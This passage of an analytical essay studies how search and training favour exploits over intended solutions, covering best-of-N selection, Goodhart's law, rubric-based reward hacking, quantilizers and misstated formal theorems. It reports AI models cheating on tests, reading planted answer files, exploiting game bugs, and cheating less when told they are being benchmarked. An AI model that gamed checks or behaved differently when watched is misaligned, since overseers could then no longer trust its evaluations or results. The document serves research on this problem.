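METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR considers neither figure reliable. The wide range suggests that many of the model's apparent successes on long tasks were exploits, although the article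 doesn't give their share.

Low rates are also hard to interpret if a model can tell when someone is testing it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes a small experiment with an environment designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs. Starting the prompt with a line that identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the rate to 7%. The same line reduced the rate for Fable 5.1, the previous model, only from 57% to 53%.

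Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across peralice's whole benchmark, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But it cheated on an ordinary programming task whose grader had real flaws, and overall it seemed to exploit weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the result holds, a newer model's low cheating rate on a recognisable test may be a poor predictor of how many of its accepted solutions elsewhere are exploits.

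## Optimising a score among accepted solutions

The searches discussed so far submit the first solution that the verifier accepts, or pick at random among those it accepts. Many others collect several accepted solutions and submit the one with the best score, such as the fastest program or the cheapest plan. This is the hardest case for the view that the ratio of exploits to intended solutions determines what a search returns. Drawing more solutions can change how often the search returns an exploit on a single task, even when the specification and the generator stay the same.

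Suppose a generator draws with equal probability from 1,000 accepted solutions, 10 of which are exploits. A single draw is an exploit 1% of the time. If the search instead makes N draws with replacement and submits the best-scoring one, the chance of submitting an exploit depends on how the exploits rank by score. If they are the ten best-scoring solutions, the search submits an exploit whenever it draws at least one, which has probability 1 − 0.99^N.

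| Draws | Exploits are the ten cheapest | Exploits rank 11th to 20th | Exploits are the ten most expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.7% | almost 0% |
| 100 | 63% | 23% | almost 0% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 0.004% | almost 0% |

The ratio in the full set is 1 to 99 in every column, but it predicts the probability of an exploit only in the top row. In the middle column, that probability peaks at about 25% near 69 draws, then falls as the search begins to find the ten intended solutions that score even better. The best of N draws usually comes from roughly the best-scoring 1/N of the set, so the probability of an exploit depends mainly on the ratio in that part of the set.

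This is consistent with the four-premise argument, which allowed for a score that favours one kind of solution. But it means the conclusion about repeated draws applies only to searches that don't rank the solutions they accept.

Exploits often score best when the score rewards doing less work, because an exploit can skip work that the specification should have required but didn't. For example, a program can't sort a list without reading it, so any accepted program that finishes in less time than reading the list takes must be an exploit. Other scores may rank exploits last. If the score were the number of held-back tests passed, a program that always returns an empty list would do badly, and a longer search would be less likely to return it.

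### Precision at the top of the scale

Iyengar proves a general formula for this kind of selection. Sort the possible scores into bins, from lowest to highest. Let r[b] be the probability that a candidate's score falls in bin b, r_c[b] the probability that it falls there and the candidate is correct, and R_b the probability that it falls in bin b or lower. If the search submits the top-scoring of N independent candidates and breaks ties at random, then

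P(correct submission) = Σ_b (R_b^N − R_{b−1}^N) × r_c[b]/r[b].

The probability that all N candidates score in bin b or lower is R_b^N. Subtracting the probability that they all score below bin b gives the probability that the best candidate is in bin b. The factor r_c[b]/r[b] is the bin's precision, the proportion of its candidates that are correct. As N grows, R_b^N shrinks to zero for every bin below the top occupied one and stays at 1 for that bin, so the probability of a correct submission tends to that bin's precision.

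Iyengar states the formula for all candidates, but it also applies to accepted ones. In the example where the exploits score highest, the top bin holds the ten exploits and has a precision of 0, while the other bin holds the 990 intended solutions and has a precision of 1. The formula then gives 0.99^N.

For a continuous score, the corresponding quantity is the probability that a candidate with score y is correct. If this probability approaches a limit L as y nears the top of the scale, the probability of a correct submission also approaches L as the search grows. If bands of exploits and intended solutions instead alternate all the way up the scale, there may be no limit, and the share of exploits could keep rising and falling as the search grows.

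In Iyengar's data, the highest-scoring answer can be more or less reliable than the accepted answers as a whole. One score combined the outputs of many judges and reward models. On MATH-500, the answer with the highest score was correct 86–93% of the time with 4 to 64 samples, compared with about 81% when language-model judges accepted or rejected answers. On GPQA, the highest-scoring answer was correct about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for a single call to a judge.

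A small trial run may reveal little about the best-scoring solutions. Fifty random draws from the 1,000 solutions contain no exploit 61% of the time, yet the best-scoring of 1,000 draws is almost certainly an exploit. Iyengar had a similar difficulty forecasting a coding agent's results on SWE-bench. Replacing the observed extremes of the score distribution with those of a bell curve turned a 5-point overestimate of success into a 7-point underestimate. The ratio is fairly easy to measure among ordinary accepted solutions, but among the best one in 10,000 it takes many thousands of samples or some knowledge of why solutions score well.

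### Goodhart's law at the extremes

Goodhart's law covers several mechanisms, and only some of them make further optimisation harmful. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four. It uses G(s) for the true goodness of a state s and M(s) for the measure, and considers the effect of selecting states where M(s) is above a threshold c.

In the regressional form, the measure M is the goal G plus random noise. A high M is partly due to lucky noise, so G is lower than M suggests, but selection still raises G on average. In the extremal form, selection reaches states where the usual relationship between M and G no longer holds. In the other two forms, someone intervenes in the system in a way that breaks the link between M and G, or another agent games the measure.

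Manheim and Garrabrant give two ways for the extremal form to arise. The measure may be a simplification that worked only for the cases people had observed, or the relationship between the measure and the goal may change beyond some point. For example, a wind gauge can read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for, so its readings no longer relate to wind damage in the usual way. Sorting programs also have such a point, because a program can only score a time shorter than it takes to read the list by using an exploit.

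*Embedded Agency* (2019) observes that typical outputs avoid the extremal form, but optimising too hard produces outputs outside the typical range. The extremal form is harder to anticipate than the regressional form because the change can be sharp. Someone who has looked only at typical accepted programs may find that faster programs are also better written, and so have no warning that the fastest are exploits.

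Whether the highest-scoring solutions are bad depends largely on how extreme the score's errors can be. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the model M = G + ξ, where M is the score, G is the goal and ξ is the error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the Goodhart effect is very weak. If very large errors are more common than very large values of G (more precisely, if ξ has a power-law tail thicker than G's), M and G become negatively correlated among the top values of M. An extreme score is then more likely to come from an extreme error than from an excellent solution. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the analysis to errors that depend on the goal. This seems closer to exploits, where a program scores high because it leaves out part of what the author wanted.

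*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through a model small enough to calculate exactly. One of its scores overrates two outputs that are poor but initially rare. Before optimisation, the average true reward was 0.31. As the optimiser shifted probability towards high-scoring outputs, true reward rose to about 0.67, then fell to 0.40 with stronger optimisation. The early gains came from dropping common outputs that had both low scores and low true reward, and anyone who measured only that stage would have concluded that the score worked well.

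*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "hacking threshold" for the point where true reward starts to fall. It also examines "soft" best-of-n, which draws n answers and picks one at random, favouring high scores. In a simple mathematical example, this reduced the loss from picking the top score while still improving on the original distribution. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers the scores of answers about which the reward model is uncertain, because the model may be accurate only on typical answers. Both methods keep the search away from the least trustworthy scores without having to identify which answers are exploits.

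### Training against a rubric

Reinforcement learning optimises a score by changing the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely, rather than by drawing many answers and keeping the best. After enough rounds, the model may routinely produce answers that it would almost never have produced before. SpecBench's agents optimised without such training, and their visible scores diverged from their real ones over long runs.

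*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) followed this process in medicine and science. Each question came with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria such as facts that an answer should mention. A language model judged which criteria each answer met, and the reward was the weighted proportion met. The main model trained was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In some runs the judge was GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with a panel of three much stronger models on 76–83% of criteria before training. In other runs the judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the panel on 92%.

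Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria the judge had newly credited since the previous check and measured how many the whole panel rejected. They call this the exploitation rate.

| Subject | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with physician-written rubrics, performance after training with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while with the strong judge it was still improving at the end. Medical runs with two larger models, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

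These rates are the share of exploits among newly credited criteria, not among all the credit the model received. Such a rate can rise because the model runs out of real improvements, much as a benchmark's last unsolved tasks yield more exploits. That probably explains part of the rise, since the panel's score stopped improving. But the weak judge's kinds of mistake hardly changed during training. It kept giving credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or only touched on the right topic. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake about a seventh as often. The model therefore seems to have produced more answers that exploited weaknesses the weak judge already had.

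The results are evidence against the claim that harder optimisation must raise the rate of exploitation, because the rate stayed roughly flat under the strong judge with the same questions, rubrics and training settings. They are also evidence against using the ratio measured before training as a forecast. Training changed how much weight the model gave to exploits and honest answers, and the size of the change depended on which mistakes the judge rewarded.

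### How far a judge resembles a specification

The exploitation rates above measure errors by the judge, which gave credit for criteria that the answers didn't meet. A sound proof checker makes no such errors, so the rise from 39% to 65% provides little evidence about how often optimisation would exploit a weak formal specification.

Another of Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments is a closer analogue, because it combines good judging with an incomplete rubric. They compared the original model's answers with those of the medical model trained using the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when judging with the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging overall quality without them.

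On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. This is unsurprising, because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% depended on checking that a claim was true or that something unwanted was absent. The model had learned to write long answers that covered the listed points but often included false claims that no criterion penalised.

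The comparison has weaknesses. The panel consisted of language models, and its preference when judging without rubrics may partly reflect a bias toward short answers. The researchers ran each training configuration only once and did not test whether rebalancing the rubrics would fix the problem. Still, the fall in factual correctness is hard to explain as a stylistic preference, and all three judges agreed on the direction of the changes.

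Unlike a formal specification, a rubric gives partial credit even when it is applied perfectly. The model can nearly always gain another point, so the pressure on it continues. A formal specification only accepts or rejects a solution, which allows the clear stopping point that Dalrymple and colleagues wanted, unless accepted solutions are also scored on something such as speed or length.

When a score is unavoidable, one can try to stop training before exploits dominate. The training reward is a poor guide to when to stop, because under the weak judge it peaked at or near the end of every run, long after the panel's score had peaked. Mahmoud and colleagues found a better signal. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probability it assigned to those answers when the rubric was hidden. In every run, this gap reached its minimum within 100 training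 steps of the panel's peak, and measuring it required no outside judge.

### Quantilizers

Another approach limits how strongly a search may favour any one solution. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilization, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A q-quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, ranks the options by score, and picks at random from the best fraction q. With q = 0.1, it picks from the top 10%. With q = 1, it samples from the base distribution, and as q approaches 0, it becomes an ordinary maximiser.

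The method guarantees that the probability of an exploit is at most 1/q times its probability in the base distribution. To see why, let D(a) be the base probability of solution a. The quantilizer goes down the ranking until the solutions it has kept hold a total probability of q, then divides their probabilities by q so that they add up to 1. A kept solution therefore has probability D(a)/q. A solution on the boundary may have less, because only part of its probability fits, and everything below has none. So the new probability satisfies Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every solution, and adding this up over the set of exploits U gives

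Q(U) ≤ D(U)/q.

The proof doesn't depend on which solutions are exploits or how they score. Weighting the same sum by the harm each solution does shows that the expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times that from its base distribution.

In the example where the exploits are the ten best-scoring solutions, they have a total base probability of 1%, so a 0.1-quantilizer returns one at most 10% of the time. It reaches this limit because it samples from the 100 best-scoring solutions, which include all ten exploits. Taking the best of N draws has a similar guarantee, with N in place of 1/q, because N draws include a given solution a with probability at most N × D(a). Under the same limit, though, the quantilizer achieves a better expected score.

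| Largest permitted increase in a solution's probability | Quantilizer: exploits | Quantilizer: average rank by cost | Best of N: exploits | Best of N: average rank by cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2% | 250.5 | 2.0% | 333.8 |
| 10 times | 10% | 50.5 | 9.6% | 91.4 |
| 100 times | 100% | 5.5 | 63% | 10.4 |

Taylor proves that a quantilizer achieves the best possible expected score when no solution may have more than 1/q times its base probability. It gives that maximum to the highest-scoring solutions until the probabilities add up to 1. Any rule with a better expected score must exceed the limit for some solution, and the guarantee would fail if that solution were the only harmful one.

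The bottom row shows the guarantee's main weakness. Once q is as small as the exploits' base probability, the bound reaches 100% and rules nothing out. A safe q therefore depends on the share of exploits in the base distribution, which the author usually doesn't know. If an exploit does as much harm as moving 5,000 places down the order of cost, the expected loss is about 500q from choosing costlier solutions plus 50/q from exploits. This total is lowest when q is about 0.32. If exploits were a hundred times rarer, the best q would be ten times smaller.

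Filtering by the verifier also weakens the protection. If only one in a million of a generator's candidates passes, an exploit's share of the accepted solutions may be a million times its share of the candidates. Quantilizing among accepted solutions can increase that share by a further factor of up to 1/q. The base distribution in the guarantee must therefore be the distribution of accepted solutions. Showing that the generator behaves carefully before verification is not enough to show that it is safe.

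*Another view of quantilizers*, Taylor's January 2016 post, connects the method to Goodhart's law. Suppose we know only that a score doesn't overrate solutions by much on average over the base distribution. It could still overrate a very rare solution enormously, because that solution hardly affects the average, and a maximiser may pick it. A quantilizer, for some value of q, gives the best guaranteed result in this situation.

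The guarantee assumes that solutions can be much worse than their scores suggest but not much better. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) considers a case where this assumption fails. If half of a person's ordinary actions have large hidden benefits and half have equally large hidden harms, the average looks harmless, but a quantilizer could keep only the harmful half. When hidden benefits and harms have no limit, only copying the base distribution keeps a guarantee. Exploits fit the original assumption fairly well, since they are by definition worse than the specification implies.

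Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks and games. In a pinball game, a system can score without limit by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer doesn't want. Systems that maximised the score exploited it on all three tasks, and quantilizers did better than these systems by the designer's standard. But quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation of human players on two of the tasks, including pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. On the third, a hopping robot, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) similarly finds that when an agent's reward signal is wrong in some states, quantilizing may give up a lot of observed reward, but the true reward is often higher.

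Choosing the base distribution is harder, because a quantilizer offers little protection against exploits that are already common in it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* also considers a score that overrates the most familiar output rather than a rare one. With that score, even an optimiser that could make only limited changes to the distribution reduced the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.04.

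Repeated decisions also weaken the guarantee, as MIRI acknowledges in its summary. An agent that picks from the best half of its options at each of 20 steps at most doubles the probability of any one option, but it can make a particular sequence of 20 options about a million times more likely. The agent could therefore still carry out an exploit made up of many individually ordinary steps. Quantilizing over whole plans avoids this but requires a base distribution over whole plans and a way to sample from it.

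For moderate values of q, sampling is easy. If q is one in ten, for example, a system can draw 100 accepted solutions and pick one of the ten best at random. Sampling becomes impractical when useful solutions are so rare that q must be one in a billion. A system would then have to learn to produce such solutions directly while keeping the proportions of the base distribution. In a comment in a newsletter by Forethought, a research organisation, an author calls training a quantilizer an open problem. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a reference page on an online forum, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design that could be built.

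## How order, simplicity and ease decide which solution is found first

Quantilizers and best-of-N selection choose among solutions that a search has already collected. Many searches instead stop as soon as the verifier accepts a solution, so their result depends on which passing solution they find first.

Search order is the sequence in which a tool tries candidates. Simplicity is how short a solution is in some fixed language. Ease is how little work it takes to find a solution and get it accepted. These three don't always coincide, though people often confuse them because short solutions tend to be easy to find and many tools try them early. The ten-digit code to a safe is short, but finding it may take billions of guesses, while a language model usually writes a much longer textbook sorting routine at the first attempt. The repair systems SPR and Prophet tried the same patches in different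 orders, and the order alone changed how often a correct patch came first.

Order, simplicity and ease can all favour exploits even if the search isn't designed to find loopholes. Every intended solution is also an accepted one, so the shortest accepted solution is never longer than the shortest intended one. A search that takes the shortest accepted solution therefore returns an intended one only if no exploit is shorter. The same reasoning applies to a search that takes the easiest solution.

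### Enumerating from the shortest up

In the pair-of-bits example, the input bits are x and y, and a program is a pair of expressions, one for each output bit. The expressions can use the symbols 0, 1, x, y, min and max. A program's size is the number of these symbols it contains, plus one for the pairing, so (0, x) has size 3. The program that sorts the bits is (min(x, y), max(x, y)), which has size 7.

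There are 16 pairs of size 3. The specification requires only non-decreasing output, so a pair passes if its first entry never exceeds its second. Nine pairs pass without sorting the input: the four that start with 0, three others that end with 1, (x, x), and (y, y).

| Size | Programs | Programs that meet the specification | Programs that sort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 9 | 0 |
| 5 | 256 | 144 | 0 |
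| 7 | 5,120 | 2,884 | 4 |

An enumerator that tries candidates from smallest to largest must return an exploit, whatever order it uses within each size. If it tries the symbols in the order listed above, its first candidate is (0, 0), the constant function 00, and the verifier accepts it. If the author kept rejecting exploits by hand and restarting the search, the enumerator would return 153 of them before reaching size 7.

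Counting behaviours would not have predicted this result. The language can express only 20 of the 81 functions that satisfy the specification, and one of the 20 is the sort. If each of the 20 were equally likely to be found first, the sort would have a 5% chance, but a search in order of size never finds it first.

Small changes to the language or the search order don't make the tool find the sort first. Without the constants 0 and 1, (x, x) and (y, y) still pass at size 3. If the tool skips every program that doesn't use both inputs, nothing passes at size 3, but several exploits pass at size 5. One is (min(x, y), y), which is closer to what the author wanted. It is right on three inputs but returns 00 for the input 10. To return the sort first, the tool would have to start with the kind of program people write, which is roughly what Prophet does with patches. A built-in sorting operation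 could also help by making the sort as short as a constant function, but the tool would still have to try it before nine exploits of the same size.

### The case for short solutions

*Occam's Razor* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth, 1987) gives a well-known mathematical argument for short solutions. It proves that a sufficiently short rule that fits a learner's examples will probably hold on new cases too.

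The core of the proof is a count. Fix a set of H possible rules before seeing any examples, and call a rule bad if it is wrong in more than a fraction ε of cases. A particular bad rule fits m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. The probability that any bad rule at all fits them is therefore at most

H × (1 − ε)^m.

There are fewer than 2^(L+1) rules of at most L bits, so H is small when the rules are short. With rules of up to 10 bits, 1,223 examples are enough for 99% confidence that every rule that fits them is right at least 99% of the time. With rules of up to 20 bits, 1,917 are enough. The full theorem also covers rules that get longer as the number of examples increases, as long as their length grows more slowly than that number. A rule that lists its examples grows just as fast, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

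The theorem assumes that the examples are independent, that new cases come from the same distribution and, more importantly here, that each example carries the right answer. A loose specification supplies only a test that many answers pass. The same proof then shows that a short program whose outputs are in order on the sample will probably keep its outputs in order on new cases, as the constant function 00 does for every input.

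If the author instead supplies the sorted outputs for 00, 01 and 10, no program of size 3 fits all three. The shortest program that does is (0, max(x, y)), which has size 5 and is wrong only on 11. If the author also supplies the output for 11, no program shorter than the sort fits.

Whether a preference for short programs helps the author depends on the kind of exploit. It works against exploits that memorise the tests, because they must grow as the author adds tests, while a program that computes the answer can stay the same length. But it favours exploits that omit something the author forgot to require, because omitting it makes the program shorter.

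A program's length also doesn't show how long it will run, and a very short program may run forever. In 1973, Leonid Levin described a search that balances length against running time. In phase k, it runs every program of length ℓ up to k for 2^(k−ℓ) steps, so each extra bit of length halves the number of steps a program gets. If no program produces an accepted solution, the search moves on to phase k + 1 and doubles the number of steps for each program. If a program of ℓ bits produces an accepted solution in t steps, including the time to check it, the search finds a solution within about 4 × 2^ℓ × t steps in total, provided that no program in the language is the beginning of another. In effect, the search ranks programs by ℓ + log₂ t.

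With the lengths assumed earlier for one language, 10 bits for a constant function and 16 for the sort, Levin search finds the sort first only if running and checking it takes less than roughly 1/64 of the time the constant function takes. A constant function is about as fast as a program can be, so Levin search returns an exploit here too. It is better at avoiding exploits that are short but slow, such as a program that tries a vast number of possible outputs until one meets the specification.

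### Controllers that falsify their own assumptions

Reactive synthesis generates controllers that run indefinitely and respond to their surroundings. No controller can do its job in every environment, so the specification usually takes the form "if the environment behaves as assumed, the system does what it should". This statement is true whenever its first half is false, so a controller that can make the assumption fail can satisfy the specification without doing what it should.

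For example, an engineer might require that if a corridor is clear again and again, a delivery robot makes deliveries again and again. A robot that parks in the corridor permanently meets this specification, because the corridor is then never clear. Its controller needs only one state, whereas a controller that makes deliveries has to keep track of where the robot is and what it is carrying.

*Environmentally-Friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) reports that synthesis tools often produce controllers of this kind. The tools compute a winning strategy for a game between the controller and its environment, rather than trying short controllers first. Under the usual rules, the controller also wins if it prevents an assumption from holding. Simplicity may therefore play no part in the result, even though the exploit is simple.

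### A race between arrival rates

Ease is the hardest of the three to pin down, because it depends on who is searching. One way to make it precise is to measure how often each kind of solution turns up. Suppose that a search finds exploits at an average rate of u per unit of compute and intended solutions at a rate of i, at random and independently of each other. At any moment, the next solution is u/i times as likely to be an exploit as an intended one, so

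P(an exploit comes first) = u/(u + i).

This is the share of exploits when the ratio is u/i. Writing it with rates lets us ask how a stronger search changes each one.

| Search | u | i | Chance that an exploit comes first | Average compute until the first accepted solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.01 | 99% | 0.99 |
| Both rates 10 times higher | 10 | 0.1 | 99% | 0.099 |
| Exploits 10 times, intended 1,000 times | 10 | 10 | 50% | 0.05 |
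| Exploits 1,000 times, intended 10 times | 1,000 | 0.1 | 99.99% | 0.001 |

In the third row, the stronger search finds exploits ten times as fast as the original, but its first solution is about half as likely to be an exploit. As in the earlier comparison of weaker and stronger models, whether this likelihood rises or falls depends on which grows by the larger factor, the rate of finding exploits or the rate of finding intended solutions.

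The formula assumes constant rates, which is doubtful for large tasks. An agent can't submit a working database before it has written one, but it may be able to submit a fake almost immediately. If no intended solution can appear during the first T units of compute, the chance that an exploit comes first becomes

1 − e^(−uT) × i/(u + i).

With u = 0.1 and i = 10, exploits come first only 1% of the time if there is no delay. With a delay of 10 units, they come first 64% of the time, even though intended solutions arrive a hundred times as fast once they start. A better agent that cuts the delay to 1 unit lowers this to about 10%. If the compute budget runs out before the delay T ends, every solution the search returns is an exploit.

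### Making the task harder, or the exploit

The experiments in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* come close to changing the two rates separately. Language models played text games with access to a simulated file system where the researchers had planted ways to cheat, including a file containing the answer and a copy of the game's source code with a bug in it. The software recorded a hack whenever a model read the answer file or used the bug, and the hack rate was the proportion of runs with at least one hack.

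To make the games harder to win honestly, the researchers reduced the number of guesses from six to two in Wordle, where the player has to find a five-letter word. They also added disks to the Tower of Hanoi and shuffled a sliding-tile puzzle more thoroughly. They ran five models ten times at each of five levels of difficulty. The hack rate rose steadily with difficulty for most models and games.

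The Tower of Hanoi shows how the balance between honest and cheating solutions can shift with the size of a puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving n disks honestly takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. A planted bug removes the size rule, and then 2n − 1 moves are enough. The difference is small for three disks (7 moves against 5) but large for seven (127 against 13), because each added disk roughly doubles the length of the honest solution and adds only two moves to the cheating one.

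The researchers also varied how hard it was to cheat, using only Wordle and the answer file. At the easiest of six levels, the prompt gave the file's location. At the hardest, the file was encrypted and hidden among decoys, and its key was in a different directory. Each model played 30 times per level. The hack rate fell at each harder level for GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 read the file in every run at the easiest level and never at any other, even though the second level required only listing the contents of the home directory.

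The arrival-rate model predicts both results, since a harder task lowers i and a better-hidden file lowers u. A further experiment goes against the assumption that these rates stay constant. Three models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones. They often needed several games to discover the file, but a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again. Repeating the exploit takes almost no work once a model has found it. An agent that keeps its memory from task to task could therefore produce a rising share of exploits even if its model and specifications stay the same.

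Like most of the cheating rates reported for newer models, the hack rate is not the share of exploits among successes, and it may include some innocent behaviour. The standard Wordle prompt didn't forbid looking at other files, and the researchers accept that a model may open one out of curiosity. When a prompt banned hacking, the rate fell but did not reach zero. Because the researchers planted the exploits themselves, the absolute rates are a poor guide to ordinary tasks, and the direction of the changes is more informative.

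### A simple exploit that search missed

Lee, Kim and Park (2026) examined about the simplest exploit possible in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*. Their agent designed machine-learning pipelines and explained each design in a list of claims, for example that a certain input feature was important. A verifier tested each claim by contradicting it. In this example, it removed the feature, retrained the model and measured how far accuracy fell. The explanation's score was essentially the average fall over all claims.

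An agent can raise an average by dropping the low values. If two of eight claims each produce a fall of 0.04 and the other six produce none, the score is 0.01. If the agent states only those two, the score rises to 0.04, although the pipeline is no better and the explanation contains nothing new.

Lee and colleagues let the agent search for pipelines that scored well on accuracy plus a weighted verifier score. They tried five weights, from 0 to 20, on six datasets. If stronger optimisation pressure led the search to this exploit, the lists should have got shorter as the weight rose. They found no significant trend, even when the verifier's influence on the objective was more than 100 times what it was in their original system. The verifier did affect the search, changing the returned pipeline in more than 70% of runs at the two highest weights.

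The researchers then told the agent how the scoring worked and asked it to state fewer claims without losing accuracy. Its lists of claims shrank by 18% to 35% on four of the six datasets and hardly changed on the other two. So the agent could shorten its lists on at least those four datasets, but the search had not led it to do so.

Lee and colleagues call this null result "largely structural", and it isn't evidence that the verifier is robust. The feedback to the agent never mentioned the number of claims, so the agent had little chance of noticing that shorter lists score better. Each run also produced only 16 to 19 proposals, or at most 38 with twice the base budget. The verifier actually used tested some claims in groups, so deleting a claim didn't always raise the score. The study used one model, and its statistical tests could detect only strong trends. It still separates simplicity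 from ease unusually clearly, because the exploit only required deleting a few lines, yet u was close to zero for this search.

Access to the verifier seemed to change this. On four of the six datasets, when the agent could test features before submitting its explanation, it made fewer claims and a higher proportion of them passed. Most of these changes were within the normal variation between runs. On one dataset, a credit-scoring task, the proportion that passed rose from 40% to 50% while the explanation's score on held-out data fell by about half. A quirk of the scoring may account for part of that fall.

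### Theorems that are easier as written

Mathematics has the best counts of which solutions are found first, because mathematicians have started to check whether the theorems AI systems prove are the ones people meant. A mistake in stating a theorem can make it easier, harder or impossible to prove. A prover is likely to prove the easy ones early and can never prove the impossible ones.

Open problems are probably the most exposed to unintended solutions. People have often tried and failed to solve the intended version at least a few times, which suggests a low i. Possibly no one has tried the literal version, because human readers tend to correct a mistake in the problem statement without noticing it.

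*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection, run by Google DeepMind, of 7,559 mathematical statements written in Lean, of which 1,642 are open research problems. Contributors have corrected 291 statements that did not match the source's intended meaning. In 48% of cases, the person or program that wrote the Lean version had misrepresented the source, for example by leaving out a hypothesis. In 35%, the cause was a subtlety of Lean, such as its natural numbers including 0. About 5% came from errors in the source.

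One definition in the collection was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. The first version required every coefficient Lean assigns to a polynomial to be odd, including the infinitely many zeros above its degree. Zero is even, so no polynomial met the definition, and every claim about all such polynomials was vacuously true.

Another statement came from the mathematician Ben Green's list of open problems. The question is whether two sets of whole numbers between 1 and N, each with at least N^0.49 members, must have a composite number among their sums. Green meant this for large N, but the Lean version covered every N from 1 upwards. It is false for N = 1, because both sets are then {1} and the only sum is 2, which is prime.

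Automated provers regularly attempt the whole collection, and *Formal Conjectures* reports that people who inspect the results mostly find faulty statements. Yet statements that are too easy seem rare. An audit of 100 statements, none of them open problems, found 14 unfaithful ones. Of these, four were impossible to prove, seven were at least as hard as the originals, and three were weaker than intended.

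These findings fit together if weak statements are much easier to settle. Suppose that 3 in 100 open problems are stated more weakly than intended and a prover settles all three. They will then outnumber its genuine successes unless it also settles more than about 3% of the rest. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran an agent called AlphaProof Nexus on 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It solved nine (2.5%) whose statements experts then confirmed. At that success rate, most of what a prover settles would be weak statements even if only 3% of statements were weak. The audit didn't cover open problems, though, so the true percentage of weak statements among them could be higher or lower.

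The clearest count comes from answers written in ordinary language. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) gave Aletheia, an agent built on Google's Gemini, 700 Erdős problems listed as open. Aletheia's verifier flagged 212 of its answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians graded these, set aside 12 as ambiguous, and sorted the other 200 as follows.

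| Grade | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct for a reading that missed Erdős's intent | 50 |
| Correct and as intended | 13 |

The 137 flawed answers are failures of the verifier, and a proof checker could have caught them. The 50 exploits would have passed a proof checker that used the same reading of the problem. They make up 79% of the 63 technically correct answers, or almost four exploits for each intended solution.

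Much of this was avoidable. Some problems had errors or omissions on the website that lists them or in Erdős's own papers. More often, a technical term had several valid meanings, and Feng and colleagues had not given Aletheia the website's explanation of which one it uses. The ratio of four to one therefore reflects the missing context in the prompt as much as the problems themselves. Some of the unintended readings were also not trivial. For Erdős problem 75, Aletheia correctly solved a substantial problem, and outside experts only later pointed out that Erdős had misstated it in the paper that the website copied.

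Ease also affects which intended solutions are found first. A problem listed as open can still have an easy intended solution if the answer can be looked up. Eight of the 13 intended solutions were already in the literature, and Aletheia had either located or rediscovered them. Feng and colleagues counted the other five as apparently new, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) later put the number at four. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) lists ten Erdős problems for which GPT-5 helped locate published solutions.

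When mathematicians correct a statement, an AI system can sometimes solve the intended version soon afterwards. Two of the problems that AlphaProof Nexus solved involve the "density" of a set of whole numbers, roughly the proportion of numbers that belong to it. As one counts further, this proportion may approach a limit, called the exact (or natural) density. If it keeps fluctuating, the set still has an upper density, defined from the proportion's highest recurring values, and a lower density, defined from its lowest. The agent first proved results about exact density. After the wording was changed to lower density in one problem and upper density in the other, the agent solved both again.

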